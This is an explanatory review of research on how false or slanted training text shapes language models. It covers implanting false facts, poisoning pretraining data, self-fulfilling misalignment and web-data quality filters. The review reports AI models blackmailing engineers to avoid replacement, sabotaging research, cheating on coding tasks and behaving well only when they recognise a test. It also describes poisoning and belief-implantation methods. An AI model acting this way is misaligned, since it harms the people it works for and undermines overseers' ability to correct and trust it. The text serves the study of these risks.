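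Further training can also damage a model even when every sentence in the training text is true. In a separate test, Tian and Rizoiu asked Llama-3.1-8B to write A or B to show which group contained a country's capital. The truthfully trained control repeated a passage of background text in reply to all 768 prompts, although it had answered every direct question about the capitals correctly. After false training, the model gave no valid answer to 648 of the prompts, but given the control's result, the false content may not be the cause.

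General knowledge tests show the same problem. After training on text claiming that Spain's capital is Beijing, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower than the original model on MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects. It scored only 0.31 points lower than a control model trained on truthful text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false claim.

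### The bushfire story and its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, police in New South Wales said they had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Many of the others faced action for something else, and some received only a caution. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

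Three models were trained on the posts, three on corrected versions of the same posts and three on neutral text. The posts appeared in 100 passages and made up 1.76% of the training text. The paper's main text identifies the models as Qwen3.5, but the appendix gives the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

The models trained on the false posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. The neutral models did so in one answer and the corrected models in three. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false claims came in answers to those ten. The three models trained on the false posts varied a lot, making the claim in two, five and eight of their 12 answers each.

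Only seven of the 15 answers contained the number 183. The others contained different numbers, such as 13, 18 or 133, and one briefing included the claim that "13 people were arrested for arson". A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To find out which part of the posts led the models to make the claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages in four versions. Each version gave the number as 24 or 183 and described either charges over alleged deliberate fires or arrests for arson. Models trained on the arrest wording made false arrest claims in seven of 12 answers when the number was 24 and in eight of 12 when it was 183. Models trained on the charges wording never made that claim, even with the inflated number. They did repeat 183 in five of 12 answers when the passages contained it, so the models could learn the wrong number and the false arrest claim separately.

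The same could happen with stories about AI. A model trained on headlines about the blackmail test might lose the 84% figure and still write that Claude threatens engineers who try to replace it. If the wording of a headline caused this, correcting the number would not help much.

Later in training, the models also repeated the false number less often, but their answers were still usually too high. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number, 24, is below both. The models trained on false documents gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early point in training and in three at a late point. Over the same period, wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Of the 22 replies that had given 183, 15 changed to 133, which is still above both limits.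 The increase in wrong results came from other replies.

The false posts explain only part of those 86 errors. The neutral models, which were not trained on the posts, got 68 of the 96 wrong, and the models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong. No model gave the right number by the end of training. In their longer answers, the models trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged about as often as those trained on false posts (18 answers compared with 17). Accurate posts mostly kept these small models from inventing arson arrests, but did not reliably teach them the facts.

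### What correction repaired

The "corrected" bushfire models had never read the false posts, so training them was different from repairing a model that has already learned a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu tried such a repair on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the capital cities.

The researchers first continued training on text that left out the affected countries, to see whether the false capitals would become less common in the answers. Instead, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

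Training on true statements repaired the direct answers. In one experiment, where false sentences had replaced all the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, they found the right card only 10.8% of the time, worse than picking at random from eight cards. Control models given the same correction found it 88.4% of the time.

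Figures in Tian and Rizoiu's appendix indicate that the correction did most of the damage to the models' decisions. Before it, the falsely trained models had picked the right card in 81.1% to 93.5% of games. The paper concludes that correction brings back the fact but not "the decisions built on it", which suggests instead that the false training had ruined the decisions and the correction failed to repair them. The corrected models did not return to the false capital, picking its card on only 25 of 825 boards. They had stopped answering the group questions sensibly and said "true" about half the time, whatever the right answer was. The same correction did not harm the controls, so the earlier false training probably made the models fragile, but the experiment does not show how.

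The result was milder when the false sentences had appeared alongside true ones. Correction then restored 98.8% of the direct preferences, and the models' accuracy in the game was 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before the correction. This version represents web text better, because accurate accounts of an event usually exist there alongside the false ones. Some effect of the false sentences remained after correction. When Tian and Rizoiu told the corrected models to use the false capital, the models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected controls.

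Putting the facts in the prompt worked without retraining. When the prompt explained the difference between legal action and charges over deliberate fires, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false bushfire documents mentioned arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of people charged.

### How deeply models hold a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied false facts that models had learned from much richer material. For each of 24 false facts, the researchers had a model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually one fact at a time. They say a model believes a false fact if it treats that fact the way it treats what it learned in pretraining.

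One of the facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested such beliefs in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in other tasks? They asked for software for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery and for an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
- Resistance to challenge: does the model give the fact up under pressure? They told it that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the errors in a false text, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
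- Internal representation: do the model's internal activations look the same as they do for a true statement? They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the implanted facts.

Most of the implanted facts passed most of these tests. The models used them in tasks, defended them in arguments, and produced activations that the probe labelled as true. When the researchers stated the false fact only in the prompt, Llama also used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. More time to think made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position in at most about 10% of its reasoning, even when told to question what it knew.

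Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted false facts from true ones. It did better at finding the false ones and caught most of them, but it missed all five events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Those were the most plausible facts in the set.

Plausibility also mattered in the other tests. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well how firmly a claim would take hold from the probability the original model assigned to it. Belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge was fragile. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, applied the false law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People do something similar, called the continued influence effect, when they keep reasoning from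 a claim they know is false.

Popular errors about AI are usually plausible. Basic science doesn't rule out an Army neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, or a drone that attacked its operator in a simulation. If these results carry over, models should learn such stories more easily than a false law of gravity.

### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, so it had either not used that ability during training or learned the content anyway.

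Only one approach fully prevented the model from believing the false facts. The researchers trained it on conversations with instructions stating that the facts were false and that the model should pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions, the model answered truthfully. They suspect it had learned to play a role while keeping its ordinary knowledge separate. The same instructions worked less well at the top of a document that wasn't a conversation.

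The models' belief in the claim was about as strong whether the documents attributed it to real institutions, to invented ones or to nobody.

Several people who retold the tank story called it a legend or an urban myth. These results suggest that such a label may not stop a model from learning the story as fact. They don't show that debunking articles are harmful, because every document in the experiment asserted the false fact after its warning. Slocum and colleagues did not test documents that argue against a false claim from beginning to end.

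### Why the two studies differ

Slocum and colleagues found that models used false facts in many tasks, while Tian and Rizoiu found that the facts mostly stayed in direct answers. Variety in the documents could explain much of this difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. More variety hardly affected direct answers but made the models much more likely to use the fact elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu's sentences about capitals came from only five templates.

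The studies also used different models and different kinds of decisions, so variety is probably not the whole explanation. If variety matters as much as it seems to, an error in a hundred copies of one news story should do less damage than the same error in a lecture, a textbook, a news article and a forum argument, which is how the tank story has spread.

### Dose, model size and ordinary pretraining

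These experiments use far more false text than any one error about AI could account for on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal conditions in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained small models from scratch on data containing traces of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

| Experiment | Slanted or false text | Share of the training text |
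|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, 24 false facts | 40,000 documents per fact | Half of the documents |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals (two smallest models) | 1,000 sentences per country | About 35% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 passages | 1.76% |
| Graf and colleagues, company preferences | 40 short passages, repeated | 0.001% to 0.1% |

When Slocum and colleagues trained models on fewer documents, the models usually began to treat a claim as true at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens (words or word fragments). In a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, five million would be 0.00005%, one twentieth of the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tested. Those five million tokens would still be 10,000 separate documents that all repeat the same error in the same way.

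These studies don't show whether the share of false documents or their absolute number matters more. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, however large the training set was. A trigger is a phrase that hardly appears anywhere else, so no other text contradicts it, whereas a false claim about a well-known event is contradicted by accurate accounts.

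Models can seem to adopt false beliefs suddenly as the dose of false text grows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on mixtures of true and false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of responses flipped abruptly from right to wrong. Part of this abruptness may come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, the share of false capitals that beat the true ones in a direct comparison rose from 54.5% to 100% when the dose doubled from 500 to 1,000 sentences. The model's underlying preference moved less sharply, but it crossed the halfway point, where the winner changes.

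In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. When slanted text made up 0.001% of its training data (about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short passages), its preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using no slanted text, and most of the effect disappeared, leaving the largest model 2.3 points above its control.

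This matters for the other experiments because Slocum and colleagues started from a model that had already been through post-training, and did no further training that could weaken the false facts. An error from the web enters during pretraining, and the developer's later training may weaken it. It is unclear whether this applies to facts, since Graf and colleagues measured a preference between two companies, which has no right answer. They also chose how much slanted text to include, but they estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page has only a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, partly because few pages accept comments.

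In the three studies that varied model size, larger models were not consistently safer. Slocum and colleagues found that false facts took hold equally well or better as models grew from one billion to 72 billion parameters. In the capital game, the shift towards the false card fell from 14.4 points in the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 models to 3.1 in the largest, but Gemma-2-9B, which is larger than all three, shifted by 10.3 points. In the company experiment, larger models kept less of the slant after instruction training. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%.

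Concentrated training also has side effects that a rare claim on the web probably would not. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the false documents brought up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations, so they added ordinary web pages to the training data. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared a separate training run for each false fact with a method that needs less compute and supplies the fact in the prompt. The separate runs, with 10,000 documents each, produced the beliefs that held up best when a user pushed back, but they also made the model worse at telling real things from invented ones. The prompt method mostly preserved that ability.

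An experiment on an error about AI could use the same matched design. Researchers could write varied accounts of GPT-4's CAPTCHA test, half of which omit the help a researcher gave GPT-4, and pretrain two models that differ only in which half they read. After normal post-training, the researchers could ask each model what happened in the test, then how much independence a company should give its AI agents.

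## Training experiments with text about how AI behaves

A model trained on false reports about bushfires repeats their false claims. Text about AI could also affect how a model behaves, because developers tell a chatbot that it is an AI. If a model was trained on many stories in which AIs lie to people, it may predict that an AI in its position would lie, and then lie itself.

Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, called this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving them or seeking power. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

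Several teams have tested how training on text about AI behavior affects language models. None of their experiments compares true text about AI with false text, so they provide only indirect evidence about errors.

### Four models that read different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Every model read 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage that uses longer and better documents. The models differed in what they read about AI:

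- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without the documents that a blocklist of AI-related terms had flagged, which were 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining ones. Repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action. These made up about 1% of its training text.
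- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus the same share of documents in which the AI chooses the right action.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, podcasts and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems secretly work against their developers. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook on AI safety.

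For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about an AI in a similar situation. They wrote none for the textbook questions, which therefore test whether the effect extends to scenarios the trained models had not read about.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. It includes two extra models that were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining. When testing the models after post-training, the team told each one that it was "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

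| Text about AI | Before post-training: articles / textbook | After post-training: articles / textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% / 40% | 34% / 31% |
| Filtered | 31% / 22% | 28% / 23% |
| Extra misaligned-AI text throughout | 51% / 40% | 21% / 15% |
| Extra misaligned-AI text in midtraining only | 67% / 60% | 42% / 38% |
| Extra aligned-AI text throughout | 9% / 6% | 9% / 7% |
| Extra aligned-AI text in midtraining only | 6% / 4% | 14% / 13% |

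Before post-training, the results mostly fit the hypothesis. The aligned text had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The misaligned text, when spread throughout training, added only six points on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

The baseline of 45% is hard to interpret. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. If it did so on half of the questions, a score of 45% would mean that it chose the misaligned option on 40% of the rest. Some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore come from how often each chose by position. But choosing by position can't explain a score of 67%.

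The team had the resources to train each model only once. The error bars show how much a score varied with the wording of the prompt, but not how much it would vary if the team trained the same model again. A difference of six points could be due to chance.

### An awkward result after post-training

All the models went through the same post-training. The model trained on misaligned-AI text throughout scored 21% on the article questions, lower than both the unfiltered model (34%) and the filtered one (28%). It also scored lower than both under the team's other three sets of instructions. Under the simplest version of the hypothesis, it should have scored higher.

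Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on text about bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to remove. But the model trained on such text only in midtraining finished at 42%, above the baseline. The model that finished at 21% was trained on the same amount in midtraining, after ten times that amount in pretraining. The model trained on more text about misbehaving AI therefore misbehaved less, and the team has no clear explanation. With results like these, no one can predict whether more warnings on the web would make a finished chatbot behave better or worse.

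Training on ordinary web text does not seem to consistently produce a 34% rate of misaligned answers either. Other developers trained three models of about the same size without any of these documents. Under the same instruction, these models chose the misaligned option on 8% (OLMo 2), 13% (OLMo 3) and 19% (Llama 2) of the article questions. The first two rates are close to the 9% for the model trained on extra aligned text.

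The benefit of the aligned text lasted through further training on quiz questions and Python code. But the text did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. For example, all four main models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on bad medical advice.

### Depiction and truth

The filtered model is weak evidence about the effect of negative portrayals of AI, because the blocklist also removed neutral text. It deleted any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", which can mean either the design behind most language models or a common electrical device. It also deleted documents that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word such as "dangerous". The removed documents included a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics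 of military AI.

The filtered model may have done better because its training data contained less negative text about AI, or because the data contained hardly any text about AI. The model's answers to a separate set of personality questions were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

The two sets of synthetic documents make a cleaner comparison, since they differ mainly in what the AI decides to do. But both sets closely resemble the test questions. Models trained on fiction with well-behaved AIs, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, did much worse than models trained on the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues accept that the similarity between the targeted documents and the questions may be the main reason for this difference. Part of the fall from 45% to 9% could therefore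 come from the models learning how to answer this kind of question.

Neither comparison varied whether the text was true. Language models had made up all the synthetic documents, including the ones that reduced misalignment. An accurate report of the blackmail test, the plot of *The Terminator* and the false story about the Air Force drone all depict an AI that turns on people. If a model is affected by the behaviour a text depicts, whether or not the text is true, all three could have the same effect. So could an article that corrects the drone story, because it has to describe the attack. A false story about an AI that behaves well might reduce misalignment. Researchers would have to train matched models on accurate and distorted accounts of the same behaviour to find out whether errors do any extra harm.

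### Larger models and later training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training that could hide the effect.

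On the two-option questions, the versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On five of seven tests in chat form, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same. The version trained on aligned text did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned text did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the versions worked as agents, with chances to break rules or cheat on coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

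The versions trained on either kind of document scored at least as well in chat as the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in it misbehaves, may make the subject more prominent in the model and so help it learn good behaviour later. That would also fit the 21% in the earlier experiment. It is only a guess, and OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few to produce a lasting effect.

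In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training overrides what a model has read about AI. Their largest model had 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and had the model read 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

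When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, 164 of the sample decisions (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and that model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The paper gives the length of these 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. In conversation, both models endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

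These documents were not about rogue AI, and the team ran most conditions only once. Still, if so few examples can undo good behaviour that a model learned from documents, they can probably undo bad behaviour too.

Documents seem to work better when later training matches them. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of text about how they should behave, then on examples of that behaviour. The combination worked better than the examples alone for every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. Baines and colleagues also found that documents helped when the later examples fully matched them.

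### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail results

Anthropic has applied the hypothesis to Claude's behaviour in the blackmail test. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the behaviour originally came from online writing in which AI is "evil and interested in self-preservation".

The evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), a technical account, and in Anthropic's shorter public version of the same title. The researchers wanted to know whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour or had failed to remove something the model learned in pretraining. They now think it was mostly the latter.

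Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses tools. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This suggests that post-training wasn't causing the misbehaviour, though it wasn't fixing it either.

In a similar test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way its pretraining text would. They also infer that the name Claude partly calls up the character that safety training had shaped.

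They then tried to change what the model expected of AIs by training a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. None of the stories were written to match the tests, yet misbehaviour fell significantly. With a larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories about well-behaved AIs had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's models were probably much more capable, and its stories also gave the reasons for a character's choices, but nobody has tested which difference mattered.

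All this is fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but the evidence that it came from text about evil AI is much weaker. The technical account says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and it does not describe a model trained without such fiction. Many novels and films also feature human blackmailers, and a model could have learned from them that a character who is about to lose everything and discovers an affair tends to resort to blackmail.

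The success of the stories doesn't establish what caused the misbehaviour, because a very different remedy also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises users about their own ethical dilemmas. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. According to the technical account, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

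Some coverage reported the company's belief as fact. Freiberger did so in the headline *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood*, and attributed the behaviour to ChatGPT in a later line.

### Should people write differently about AI risk?

If stories about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous, people who warn about the danger might be adding to it. One commenter on Turner's post expected others to use this idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculates about AI turning evil, while another thought that people who discuss misalignment online have a responsibility to keep crawlers away from their pages. After Anthropic's post, Elon Musk joked that the blackmail was "Yud's fault", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and added "Maybe me too".

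*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, another online discussion, quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The quoted passage does not mention training data, and Amodei may have meant the effect on people. The claim that doom is inevitable is also a disputed forecast.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect occurs in experiments but doubts that it drives the behaviour of real products. It discusses an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on documents made it more likely to cheat on its tasks. Fine-tuning gives text more influence than it would have in the middle of a huge pretraining set. Every type of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour then sharply reduced the cheating.

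The group wrote *AI 2027*, so it has a stake in the answer. The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly supports its view, since text about misaligned AI had more influence when it came late in training. But the effect of this late text survived post-training, at least on two-option questions.

A single writer can change very little. An essay of 5,000 tokens is one hundred-millionth of a training set of 500 billion. Tice and colleagues added five billion tokens of misaligned-AI text in pretraining alone, equal to a million such essays, and got an increase of six points, which post-training more than reversed. All the writing about dangerous AI could matter more in total, but changing that would require most of the writers, including novelists and screenwriters, to write differently.

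Developers can add better text much more easily. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens of synthetic documents. Adding text about aligned AI late in training gave most of the benefit, and removing the negative text as well made little further difference. After post-training, models made misaligned choices on 7% of the article questions with the filter and 9% without it. These changes lowered the models' average score on seven standard tests by two to four points.

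Developers can also include the dangers in this text. In many of the aligned documents, the AI considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it.

Asking people to stop publishing warnings would also do harm. Anthropic improved its safety training because its tests had revealed the blackmail problem, and outsiders could examine those tests only because the company published them. The experiments so far give little reason to accept that harm, particularly since training on text about misaligned AI sometimes made models behave better.

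The case for caution is stronger for technical details that a model could use. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, to be sure that the scenario was not in the models' pretraining data. A model trained on text about a test may recognise the test and behave well only during it. Tice and colleagues raise a similar concern about detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it is being monitored. They think such text may be worth filtering out.

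## Data filtering: what quality filters keep and remove

Developers discard far more web text than they train on. Many start from Common Crawl, whose operators leave the archive uncurated so that researchers can use it for many purposes. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the popular filtered versions often target pornography and boilerplate, such as menu items, but not other problems. Newer pipelines also score each page for quality, but developers choose these scores to raise benchmark results rather than to remove falsehoods.

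None of the studies described here followed claims about AI through a filter, so their results apply to errors about AI only by analogy.

### One page through a pipeline

A hypothetical web page explains GPT-4's CAPTCHA test to school pupils. It is clear and well organised, but it claims that GPT-4 had no help and hired a worker by pretending to have poor eyesight. The Alignment Research Center's record contradicts both claims. In a comment below the article, a reader says that a researcher operated the browser.

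*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents an open pipeline that turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens. The first five steps below use its methods in a slightly different order. Other developers added the sixth later.

1. Text extraction: software takes the readable text out of the page's code and drops menus and adverts. It may drop the reader's comment too.
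2. Rule-based filters: the pipeline removes adult sites, pages with a lot of repeated text, and pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation. The explainer passes.
3. Language filter: a small classifier has to give the text a score of at least 0.65 for English.
4. Deduplication: the pipeline looks for near-copies of the page and keeps one of them.
5. Quality classifier: a model scores the text, and the pipeline discards it if the score is too low.
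6. Rewriting: a language model rephrases the page, for instance in the style of Wikipedia.

The early filtering steps remove the most documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a newer version of Ai2's open model, reports that rules and an English filter cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. The rules check features such as length, repetition and banned words in web addresses, so a false claim doesn't affect whether a document passes them.

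Deduplication influences how often a model reads an error. FineWeb's method breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and turns them into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If s is the share of all their five-word runs that the two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance that deduplication identifies two pages as duplicates is almost 100% when they share 90% of their runs of words, 77% when they share 75%, and 5% when they share half. Deduplication therefore removes most copies of a news agency story published under different headlines, but keeps a journalist's retelling in new words. Most of the errors in the case histories arose in retellings.

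The pipeline randomly picks which duplicate to keep, so if one site corrected a sentence in the agency story and another didn't, either version may survive. Penedo and colleagues also deduplicated each snapshot separately, because deduplicating all 96 together hardly improved the models. An outdated article that stays online can therefore enter the data once per snapshot that includes it.

### What the classifiers reward

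Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb again to make FineWeb-Edu. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rival dataset, DCLM-Baseline. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex, describes a recent successor.

| Dataset | Examples the classifier learned from | What it rewards | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 410,000 web pages with scores from Llama 3 | Coherent text that suits school teaching | MMLU rose from 33% to 37%, ARC from 46% to 57% |
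| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | About 200,000 good examples (instructions with answers, and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five") and as many random web pages | Text that resembles a helpful explanation | 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, against 35.7 with Wikipedia as the good examples |
| Alice AI (2026) | Several hundred thousand pages with labels from a large language model | Pages that contain useful facts | About 5 points more on a Russian factual test, from all changes to the data together |

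(ARC here is a set of science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI-3 or the Alignment Research Center.)

Llama 3 scored pages for FineWeb-Edu on a five-point scale. A page earned points for information on educational topics, key concepts from school curricula, coherence and an easy-to-follow style. The prompt had no criterion for accuracy. Penedo and colleagues also told Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. The false explainer would probably score well under these rules, and higher than the Alignment Research Center's own account of the test, which is accurate but full of procedural detail.

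DCLM's classifier scores a page based on its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Changing "a researcher helped" to "no researcher helped" affects only a few of these, so the true and false versions of a page would get nearly the same score.

Yandex's classifier looks for facts, but the company doesn't describe checking them against another source, and a page of false facts can look just as informative as a page of true ones. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a classifier trained on labels from a language model, whose prompt lists accuracy along with clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A language model that labels pages without looking anything up can only compare them with what it learned in training. If it learned the popular version of the CAPTCHA story, it would probably mark the explainer as accurate.

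The benchmark gains are some evidence that models learn more correct facts from filtered text, at least about school subjects. They can't show whether this holds for recent events in AI, since MMLU is older than GPT-4. *Gaperon* argues that DCLM's classifier raises the share of leaked test questions in the training data, which could inflate scores. Li and colleagues had checked for this by removing the overlaps they found with MMLU, and the model's score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

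Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate highly. For each of the two 2024 classifiers, *Nemotron-CC* (2024) listed the 1,000 websites with the most pages rated high-quality, and only 368 sites were on both lists. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on educational tests, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. An article about AI could therefore pass one developer's filter and fail another's for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

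### Style and truth

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on presentation. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the form. All three classifiers generally scored the rewritten pages higher. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in all 26 subject areas of a separate sample.

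With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the rewriting moved about 6% of pages from rejection to acceptance. (The abstract gives about 7% for this classifier, but in the body of the paper that figure belongs to a different one.)

Some of the increase may be justified, since rewriting can remove clutter and make a page more useful for teaching. But the rewriting was not supposed to change any facts, so a false page could gain as much as a true one.

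The labels are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked 100 pages whose scores changed most after rewriting and asked students to score them by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, but the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### How many reader comments get through

Graf and colleagues measured how much text from reader comments survives the complete, open pipeline behind Olmo 3. Site owners often publish these comments without checking them. Of 181,857 pages in a late 2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments, and text extraction kept 71.9% of those comments.

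To test the later steps, they replaced the comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text. The rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of what was left, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Together that makes 5.5%. The overall share is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About one crawled page in 740, or 0.14%, would therefore reach the training data with its comments. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead. When the original comments were left in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters rather than 5.5%, which would raise the overall share to about 0.18%.

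Most of the losses have little to do with what the comments claim. Nearly 97% of pages have no comments, and the filters score whole pages, of which a comment may be a small part. One page passed the quality filter with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page's score was about 300 times the minimum for its topic, but both numbers were tiny, so the classifier hadn't rated the page highly.

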